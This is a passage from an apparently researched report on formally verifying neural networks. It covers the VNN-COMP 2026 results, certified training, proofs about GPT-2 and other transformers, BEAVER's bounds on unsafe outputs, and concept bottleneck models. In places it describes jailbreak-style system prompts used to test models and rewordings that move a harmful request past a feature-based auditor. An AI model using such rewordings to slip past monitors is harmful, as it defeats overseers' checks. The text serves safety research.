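Two ReLUs have four combinations of states, but three cases were enough here because the bound settled the case of negative y₁ without a split on y₂. Verifiers for large networks depend on skipping cases in this way. In the worst case they can skip none, and n undecided ReLUs produce 2ⁿ cases. At a million cases per second, 30 such ReLUs would take 18 minutes and 50 would take 36 years. A complete verifier would eventually find an answer, but users set a time limit, and many hard problems end in "unknown".

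The leading tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, builds each assumption (such as "y₁ is negative") into the bound through an adjustable number, β. It therefore doesn't need to solve a separate linear program for every case, and it can process thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). If a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can instead split the input ranges, and the difficulty then depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of ReLUs.

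### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers in the annual VNN-COMP competition since 2020. Participants and outside groups propose benchmarks, each a set of networks and specifications with time limits. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark then scores 100, and the others score in proportion.

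In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT second among seven ranked tools. The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and a main track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 specifications. These are the results for the main track:

| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Wrong or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
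| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
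| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner settled 94% of the specifications. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, settled 46%. It looks for a counterexample and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, but it doesn't use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases. That difference probably accounts for most of the gap.

The last column combines false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that prepares its counterexamples. The winner's single error was probably also an invalid counterexample, since no other tool showed that the specification was false.

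False proofs are harder to catch, because the organisers penalise one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported that all 200 specifications hold, taking about a second for each, while the winner proved 123 and ran out of time on the rest. But the people who proposed this benchmark had removed the specifications for which an extensive search found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "holds" would probably have scored just as well. ACT may have been right every time, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the results on this one can't show whether its answers were correct.

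The "proved" column also contains some answers that aren't proofs. SobolBox runs the network on many sampled inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a specification holds if none of them violates it. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound. NNV has a mode for large networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications. That seems to suggest that verifiers can handle very large networks. The winner's results on other benchmarks suggest otherwise:

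| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ResNets for photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
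| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | one pixel to 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters were easy to verify. They have only two inputs, most of their weights are zero, and researchers already knew that their structure suits fast verification. The vision transformers were much harder to verify, although they are about a thousand times smaller than the largest lattice network. All their input pixels can change at once, and their layers multiply computed values together, which is harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

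The specifications for VGG-16 range from a change to one pixel to a change to every colour value in the image. When only one pixel changes, most of the network's ReLUs are either always active or always inactive, so the verifier has few to split. Most of the winner's proofs took about ten seconds, but three took more than 1,000 seconds each. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, proved 16 specifications, and two others proved 15 each. VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the main track for which any tool proved a specification, and the proofs cover a small set of changes to a few images.

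Researchers also simplified some of the networks to make verification possible. The vision transformers have two or three layers, with three attention heads in each, and classify 59.78% and 62.21% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Both are less accurate than the stacked forests in the earlier comparison. The most accurate network in that comparison has 632 million parameters, over 8,000 times as many as either transformer. The object detector in the competition is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. Proofs about these simplified models help researchers improve verifiers, but they don't apply to the models that people deploy.

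The way specifications were selected also makes it hard to generalise from the share settled. For several image benchmarks, the proposers removed specifications that simple methods could prove, so the rest are harder than average. Some also removed those that a quick search could refute. These benchmarks are still useful for comparing tools, but their success rates don't estimate how often verification would succeed on a new network.

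Still, 207 of the 209 specifications that the winner failed to settle in the main track concern networks that process or generate images. It settled every specification for database indexes, aircraft controllers and estimates of how long an aircraft part will last. Some of these require an output to rise or fall with an input, the same kind of property that the earthquake researchers proved for trees.

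This weakens the case for trees on problems with few inputs, because if a small network is accurate enough for the task, a bank or an engineer may well be able to verify it too. But the tabular foundation models that now compete with boosted trees take in whole tables of training data, so they are probably closer to the transformers that the verifiers could not handle than to ACAS Xu.

### Training a network so that it is easy to check

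Certified training makes networks easier to verify, much as Calzavara and colleagues restricted their tree ensembles during training to make verification fast. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on the training examples. Certified training also uses a method such as IBP to bound how large the error could be anywhere in a small region around each example, and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. The network then learns to be robust and to keep its intervals narrow, so that a verifier can prove the robustness.

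Narrow intervals reduce accuracy because they generally require smaller weights and fewer ReLUs that might switch, which limits the functions that the network can learn. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six networks that its proposer trained with MTL-IBP, a method that combines the worst-case bound with examples found by attacking the network. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. The radius is the ε of local robustness. TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes.

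| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

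To get proofs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the developer accepts a network that misclassifies about one photograph in six, compared with one in sixteen for the ordinary ResNet in the earlier comparison. A third of the photographs still have no proof. At 8/255, the network misclassifies nearly half the photographs.

Verification also still takes a lot of computing time. The proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, using about 35 days of computing on them without a result. The competition then used 60 of the 60,000 checks, deliberately including hard ones, and the winner resolved 38.

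Timeouts make it difficult to say which network is better. For the ordinary CNN-7 at 2/255, the share of images classified correctly and robustly lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, depending on how many of the undecided cases are robust. For the wide version, it lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wide network could therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

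The structure of large-spread trees guarantees fast verification. Certified training only makes it more likely that a network's bounds will be tight enough, and a hard image can still lead to exponential splitting. But large-spread trees are no use for photographs, which even ordinary forests classify badly. For provably robust image classification, a certified network is probably the better choice, and it is about as accurate as the best combined Tsetlin machines. So for images, the verification premise partly holds but the accuracy premise fails.

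### Memory

Running a network requires memory for little more than its weights and the current layer's values. A verifier must also store the coefficients of its linear bounds and the slopes for each ReLU. Standard tools keep all this on a single GPU. For one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, the weights alone take about 4 gigabytes.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods from the training of large models to spread verification across two GPUs. In one of them, tensor parallelism, each GPU holds and processes half of every large matrix. For a network with one such layer, this cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. But in deeper networks, they had to use IBP for some of the intermediate bounds to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. The final bounds barely changed with two layers of 256 units, but they changed by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792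 with six. The bounds were still sound, but most likely useless for a proof.

In the second method, fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores half the weights and briefly assembles the full matrix for one layer at a time. The method gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

Neither method removes the main bottleneck in branch and bound, where slopes take up most of the memory. A verifier needs a set of slopes for every case it is processing. For a handwriting network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of about 1.5 gigabytes, a thousand times the size of the weights. Sharding the weights didn't reduce the peak and added 4 megabytes of overhead. For a vision transformer with 0.3 megabytes of weights, the peak was about 1 gigabyte. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose to spread the slopes across GPUs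 next. Users can also process fewer cases at a time, which saves memory but takes longer. More GPUs would help, but in the worst case, doubling their number only makes up for one more ReLU that has to be split.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most network verifiers model the network as a function on real numbers. The computer that runs it uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and rounds after almost every operation. Even the order of additions can affect the result, so the same network may give slightly different outputs on different machines.

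Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that a theorem can be true of a function but false of the code that computes it. The function SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of a ReLU, never decreases as x rises. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, however, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, and raising the input by about 0.000003 lowers the result to roughly 0.93749994. A proof that the output never falls as the input rises would therefore not hold for the program. Errors of this size rarely matter alone, but they can add up over many layers. Earlier work that Manino and colleagues cite found discrepancies large enough to invalidate many verifiers' safety proofs.

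An obvious remedy is to verify the program itself, as existing tools already do for ordinary software such as device drivers. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, is a compromise that accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

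Rounding also complicates the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses the specification's limits by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

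Trees are less exposed to this problem. Comparing a stored number with a threshold involves no rounding, so the program follows the path that the verifier predicts. Rounding occurs when the ensemble adds up its leaf values, but a verifier can easily bound the error in that one short sum. This gives trees an advantage even on problems where both kinds of model are small enough to verify.

### A verifier written mostly by AI

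Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, comes from Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it over two months, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck settled 3,108 specifications, compared with the winner's 3,164, and gave no wrong verdicts. It finished far ahead of tools that research groups had developed for years.

This makes a verifier much less work to build. Verification is limited partly by engineering, since many tools in the competition don't support certain layers or specifications. If an AI agent can add that support in days, it will be possible to verify more networks, and a company could have a verifier written for its own model.

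Vibecheck does not remove the underlying limits. It mostly combines known techniques, including interval-like bounds, α-CROWN's adjustable slopes and branch and bound, and it performed poorly on the same benchmarks as the winner did. It proved 111 of the 200 specifications for vision transformers. AI systems may well discover better algorithms, but because the verification problem is NP-complete, no algorithm can be fast on every network unless P = NP.

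Bugs could make an AI-written verifier untrustworthy, though human-written verifiers have them too. Two of the benchmarks are designed to catch such bugs. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and Vibecheck got all 100 right. The other contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Vibecheck settled 53 of the 60 specifications in that benchmark with no errors, while NeuralSAT, a human-written tool, made eight errors. These results are encouraging, but a verifier that passes these tests could still give a false proof on another network.

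A better solution is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for Marabou, a long-established verifier. It relies on Farkas' lemma, which says that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding them up gives an obvious contradiction. For example, x ≥ 3 and −x ≥ −2 add up to 0 ≥ 1. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them requires only arithmetic. The competition's organisers hope to require proofs from every tool eventually. It would then no longer matter whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier, as long as the checker is correct.

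## What can be proved about a language model?

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, reads and writes text as tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. There are 50,257^10, or about 10^47, possible prompts of ten tokens, a length of about seven English words. A machine that tested a billion billion prompts per second would need about 3 × 10^21 years to test them all. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but attackers sometimes type gibberish, so a proof about every prompt has to include it.

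Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier that can only submit prompts and read the answers must, in the worst case, test every prompt. Any prompt it skips could be the one that makes the model break the rule.

A proof can cover a huge number of inputs, even endlessly many. The inputs of an aircraft collision network are quantities, so one interval covers every distance between two limits. But a language model's token numbers are only labels. Tokens 4,000 and 4,001 may have nothing in common, so an interval of token numbers is not a meaningful set of prompts.

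Researchers have therefore worked with smaller sets: the points near one prompt's embedding, the possible responses to one prompt, or the inputs of a toy task. No verifiable model performs nearly as well as neural networks on open-ended text, so the alternative is to prove things about the opaque model. These results determine how much anyone can prove about it.

### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

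A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, which in the smallest GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers. A verifier can let these numbers vary by up to ε and pass the resulting ranges through the layers, as it does for other networks. The main difficulty is attention, the step that combines information from different tokens.

For each token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers: the query, the key and the value. It compares one token's query with another token's key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Both the query and the key depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound products of two uncertain numbers, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights.

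Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1. Then xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y, and both bounds are linear, so a verifier can trace either one back to the input. If x = 0.9 and y = 0.2, the product is 0.18. The second bound, 0.2, is much closer to it than the first, 0.9. If x and y swap values, the first bound is the better one. Taking the smaller of the two would always give the better bound, but the minimum isn't a linear function of x and y.

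Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a neat way around this. The smaller of x and y equals x − ReLU(x − y), and verifiers already know how to enclose a ReLU between straight lines. Putting a line of slope α below the ReLU gives

xy ≤ (1 − α)x + αy, for any α between 0 and 1.

The best earlier method effectively always set α to 0. The new method, BuFFeT, searches for good values of α, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

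The researchers tested BuFFeT on ten transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative, with 140 verification tasks for each. In each task, the embedding of one word could vary, and the verifier searched for the largest change that provably did not alter the classification. BuFFeT did about as well as the earlier method on one-layer models, but on six-layer models it proved robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large, because tighter bounds help more when errors can grow through more layers.

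BuFFeT's bounds are sound, so these are proofs, but they concern small classifiers that don't generate text. The largest standard model had six layers, and the researchers left the variance out of its normalisation step. Each proof covers one sentence in which only one word's embedding changes.

### GPT-2 and the safety factor

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, report results for a much larger model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They test whether the most probable next token remains more probable than all 50,256 others when every embedding in the prompt can vary at once. They also test BERT-tiny, a film-review classifier with 4.4 million parameters, on sentences of eight tokens.

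| Model and result | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, certified (100 inputs) | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| BERT-tiny, no successful attack | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-2, certified (50 inputs) | 98% | 92% | 40% |
| GPT-2, no successful attack | 100% | 96% | 90% |

If all the certificates are correct, the certified share can't exceed the share that survives attack, so most of these figures look close to the best possible. Whether the certificates are proofs depends on how the method handles its errors.

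To keep the ranges from widening at every layer, Zhang and colleagues approximate the whole stack of layers at once. Near the prompt's embedding x₀, they write the network f as

f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) + Jδ + R.

J contains the network's slopes at x₀, which a computer can calculate. R is the error from treating a curved function as straight. If someone can show that R stays below a known limit throughout the region, the rest of the proof is simple arithmetic.

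No tight limit on R was available, so the researchers estimated one. They measured how much the slopes changed at 30 sampled points in the region, took the largest change, and added a safety margin. For BERT-tiny, they multiplied the estimate by 1.5. For GPT-2, they handled the 20 most likely tokens similarly. For the other 50,237, they sampled 20 changes, measured how far the network's final internal vector moved, and doubled the largest movement.

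A maximum over 20 or 30 samples can be smaller than the true maximum, and no fixed multiplier is guaranteed to make up the difference. Zhang and colleagues saw this with GPT-2, where two prompts received certificates at a multiplier of 1.5 even though an attack could change their next token. Raising the multiplier to 2 removed both errors and cut the certified share at the largest radius from 54% to 40%. Attacks then found no more errors in 450 combinations of input and radius. The certified rates are therefore estimates that the researchers calibrated against attacks, and they are good evidence of robustness but not proof.

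The paper's argument that its method is sound fails, because it shows only that a closed-form limit on R always exists and is larger than the sampled estimate. A proof needs an assurance that the estimate isn't too small. Using the closed-form limit itself would give a proof, but on a small four-layer transformer that limit was roughly 75 to 2,000 times the padded estimate, so it would probably certify very little.

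The regions are also tiny, with a radius of 0.001 to 0.002, or 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest swap of one token for another. The region around a prompt should therefore contain no other prompt that a person could type. Someone who has the weights can feed in the points between tokens directly, so the result is relevant to that kind of attack. But even a perfect proof at this radius would cover almost none of the 10^47 prompts, and it would cover only the first token of the answer.

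Some of the paper's narrower results don't depend on sampling. For the first layer of GPT-2, the researchers proved that a head's largest attention weight stays on the same token. They also ran α-CROWN, which is sound, on a version of BERT-tiny with a different activation function. It certified nine of ten sentences at the two smaller radii and eight at the largest.

Verification time grows quickly with model size. In the second layer of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, checking what the attention heads attend to took about 22 seconds per input. In the 355-million-parameter version, it took about 45 minutes, and the certified share was 41%, although attacks suggested that up to 91% might be robust. Others are also working on large GPT models, and Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a method by Duong, Le and Nguyen.

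### Every response to one prompt

A second approach is to fix the prompt and determine how likely the model is to give an unacceptable response. Language models normally generate each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so one prompt can lead to many responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, add up these probabilities without having to examine every response. Suppose a user asks for someone's private email address. The model answers "Sorry" with probability 0.7, gives the address with probability 0.2, and says something else with probability 0.1. BEAVER checks the likeliest responses first:

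| Responses checked | Safe | Violating | Unresolved | Probability of a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | between 0 and 1 |
| "Sorry" | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | between 0.7 and 1 |
| "Sorry" and the address | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | between 0.7 and 0.8 |

The lower bound counts only responses known to be safe, while the upper bound also counts everything unresolved as safe. Both bounds are correct at every step, so the user can stop once the bounds are tight enough.

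Real responses have several tokens, so BEAVER builds a tree in which each branch adds one. It always extends the most probable unfinished branch, which takes one run of the network, and it stops once every unresolved branch has a probability below a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order reaches that tolerance in fewer runs. BEAVER drops very unlikely tokens to save memory but keeps their probability in the unresolved total, so the bounds still hold for the full model.

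Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, also concentrate on likely tokens, restricting the model to the most probable ones at each step and checking properties of the restricted process. This is the right process to check if the developer applies the same restriction when the model is in use. Otherwise, the proof does not cover the excluded tokens.

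BEAVER uses only the probabilities that the network outputs, so it doesn't have to bound any values inside the network. A larger model therefore makes each step slower but doesn't make the bounds looser. This allowed Wadhwa and colleagues to apply BEAVER to models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, while methods that enclose the internal values are hard to apply to models with a few hundred million.

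They used 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined a request with a system prompt designed to bring out bad behaviour. A prompt counted as safe if the model provably gave an acceptable response at least 90% of the time, and as risky if it provably did so less often. Otherwise it remained open. These are the results for toxic language and insecure program code:

| Model | Toxicity: safe | Risky | Open | Code: safe | Risky | Open |
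|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 142 | 54 | 104 | 54 | 103 | 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 281 | 18 | 59 | 117 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 262 | 38 | 19 | 120 | 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74 | 93 | 133 | 57 | 97 | 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 279 | 20 | 25 | 155 | 120 |

For three of the models, the verifier certified almost no prompts as safe for toxicity. It still settled most of the prompts for these models, proving that at least 87% were risky. For code, it failed to settle 46% of the cases.

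The 90% threshold is also lenient. A model that only just met it could give a toxic response to one in ten of these prompts, which few companies would accept. The unresolved probability makes a stricter threshold harder to prove. For Qwen2.5-14B on toxicity, BEAVER finished every branch whose probability was above 0.001 for all 300 prompts, yet the many branches it left or dropped, each with negligible probability, still added up to 39% on average.

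This limits BEAVER's advantage over ordinary sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues compare BEAVER with a sampling verifier that adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it draws. Across the five models, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky, with less than a quarter of the computation. But a plain statistical test would also settle most of these cases. If 18 of 30 sampled responses are toxic, the true share almost certainly exceeds 10%, and drawing them takes at most 960 runs of the network. BEAVER averaged 447 runs per prompt for Qwen2.5-14B, so it is competitive on computation, but certainty adds little in these cases. Certainty would be most valuable for ruling out a disastrous response that occurs one time in a million, which sampling would probably miss. To do that, BEAVER would have to bring the unresolved probability below one in a million.

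Wadhwa and colleagues also capped the responses at 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the other two. Longer responses quickly become a problem because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole response. If the most likely token always had a probability of 0.9, even the most likely 66-token response would have a probability below 0.001, so BEAVER would stop before finishing a single one.

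Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, make this limit more serious. For these models, Wadhwa and colleagues sample a chain and then bound the answer that follows it. In two such models, 22% and 49% of the chains that drafted secure code led to an answer that BEAVER certified as risky, so reading those chains would have given false reassurance. The guarantee applies only to the sampled chains, though, and the model could have written many others.

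The same holds for prompts. The researchers treat the 300 prompts as a random sample, which lets them say with 95% confidence that at least 83% of their adversarial contexts are risky on toxicity for Gemma, Llama and Qwen2.5. This result applies to the collection of jailbreak prompts they assembled, and a new kind of prompt could behave quite differently.

BEAVER weakens the idea that opaque language models cannot be formally verified. It also works around the specification problem by letting the user supply any program that labels a finished response as acceptable or not. That program was a set of pattern-matching rules for code and, for toxicity, the neural classifier Detoxify with a cut-off score of 0.5. This gives the developer an exact condition to prove, but the toxicity condition depends on another opaque model, so the proof counts a cruel response as acceptable if Detoxify doesn't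 detect the cruelty.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained network do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used it to shorten proofs about one-layer transformers whose task is to output the largest of several numbers.

Suppose a network takes four whole numbers as input, each between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer could run the network on all of them and count the correct answers. The count would prove the network's exact accuracy, but each additional number would multiply the inputs to run by 64.

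Suppose someone discovers that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The prover can check separately how much more strongly the network attends to larger numbers and whether it copies each number correctly. These checks involve only a few numbers at a time, so they take much less computation than running the network on every combination. The prover assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, which gives a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs.

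*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how the procedure can also grade explanations. A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the explanation is faithful to the network, the program needs less computation and the guarantee is closer to the true accuracy. A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, because the allowances cover the explanation's errors.

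The allowances also keep the method from working on larger networks. An explanation usually treats some weights as noise, and the proof must assume that this noise always does as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues found that these errors compound, as the ranges in interval bound propagation do, which they identify as a key obstacle. They suggest proving guarantees about typical cases instead, which would be more practical but would no longer rule out the worst cases.

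The proofs are about networks that had only attention, without the feed-forward layers that make up much of a real language model. Unlike the GPT-2 and BEAVER results, the proofs cover every input the network can receive. This is possible because the task is a toy with a simple and exact definition of the right answer.

Agarwal and colleagues try replacing the network with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that moves between them as it reads each token, multiplying numbers along the way. Computer scientists have standard methods for comparing such machines and checking their properties. The conversion covers only one-layer transformers, and the algorithm learns an approximate automaton from strings of limited length. The size of the prompt space is again a problem, because the method needs a table of outputs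 for every beginning combined with every ending. If each can be up to two GPT-2 tokens long, the table has about 6 × 10^18 entries.

### Whether the explanations fit the model

A proof that uses an explanation needs a good one, and for large language models people often get theirs from a substitute network. Each neuron in these models tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train the substitute to rewrite the model's internal vectors as a short list of active features. Each feature gets a readable label, such as "pathogen" or "workplace culture". The most common kind is a sparse autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the original vector from those few features.

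If the labels were reliable, developers could use them to write the specifications that are missing for text. For example, a developer could require the model to refuse whenever the pathogen feature is active.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give reasons to doubt this. They reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In one example, replacing words with synonyms changed the top features from growing a pathogen to workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

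The effect varied widely across models. For GPT-2's autoencoder, the average overlap scores correspond to roughly 11 of the 20 features remaining after a single synonym swap and 5 after a full rephrasing. For Gemma 2, the figures are about 17 and 14, which is much better but still a weak basis for a safety rule. Some of the instability may come from GPT-2 itself rather than its autoencoder, because GPT-2 changed its next token for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings.

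Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness without using a substitute. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head provably kept its target in every case at a radius of 0.0005, while the other did so in only one. Both heads had received the same label based on the original sentences alone.

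Ladner and Althoff also try to prove that an autoencoder matches its model. For a region around a sentence's internal vector, they use a verifier to bound the largest difference between the original and the reconstruction. Taking this bound into account during training reduced the verified difference by about 90% for the sixth layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the 20 leading features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20.

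Each of these proofs covers a single layer. Verifiers can't yet track a region of reworded prompts through the whole model, so the researchers build a separate region at each layer from the vectors that known rewordings produce there. If a new rewording produces a vector outside that region, that layer's proof doesn't cover it.

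## Do concept bottlenecks supply an interpretable competitor?

Features that researchers extract from a trained language model often have unreliable labels. Developers can instead choose named concepts before training and make every prediction pass through them. If such a model were as accurate as an opaque one, the accuracy premise would hold for images and text, and people could write specifications in terms of concepts like "striped chest" instead of pixels.

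### From pixels to concepts to a species

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this design its name and standard form. The model has two parts. The first, g, is usually a large neural network that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and outputs c = g(x), a list with one number for each concept. The second, f, computes the answer y = f(c) from those numbers alone. It is often a single linear layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

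Suppose a model distinguishes two similar birds, the Savannah sparrow and Le Conte's sparrow, by three concepts with values between 0 and 1. A positive total means Savannah. In one photograph of a Savannah sparrow, the chest is in shadow and g misses the stripes:

| Concept | Weight | Detected value | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | +3 | 0.1 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
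| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −2 | 0.8 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | −1.5 (Le Conte's) | +1.2 (Savannah) |

A user who can see the stripes changes the number for stripes from 0.1 to 1, and the answer becomes correct. An ordinary network has no such number for the user to change.

Training requires photographs labelled with both concepts and species, and uses two losses. The concept loss penalises wrong concept values. For a concept that is present, it is usually −ln(detected value). This is 2.3 for the stripes here, and would be 0.1 if g had output 0.9. The task loss penalises wrong species similarly. A total of −1.5 corresponds to an 18% probability of Savannah, so the task loss is 1.7.

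Koh and colleagues compared three ways to combine the losses. Independent training fits g and f separately, with f learning from the true concept labels. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's outputs. Joint training fits both at once to the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ sets how much the concepts matter. This lets g adjust its concept values in whatever way helps identify the species.

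### Early results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested these models on two tasks. One was to identify 200 bird species in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical signs. The X-ray column gives the root-mean-square error, which measures how far the predicted grades were from the true ones.

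| Model | Birds: wrong species | X-rays: error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network. Radiologists use the same clinical signs to assign the grade, so the concepts contain most of the information needed to predict it. On birds, the bottleneck models were between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network.

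To simulate human corrections, the researchers replaced detected concept values with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten clinical signs reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved, though large gains required correcting several groups of concepts. Independent models benefited most, since their second part had learned from true concept values. But corrections made the grades slightly less accurate in a joint X-ray model with a very low λ, where the concept values had drifted from the clinical signs they were supposed to represent.

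### Leakage

Leakage is information that reaches the output through the bottleneck but isn't covered by the concept names. For example, a value of 0.83 for "striped chest" might partly encode the shape of the head, and the second part of the model can learn to use that.

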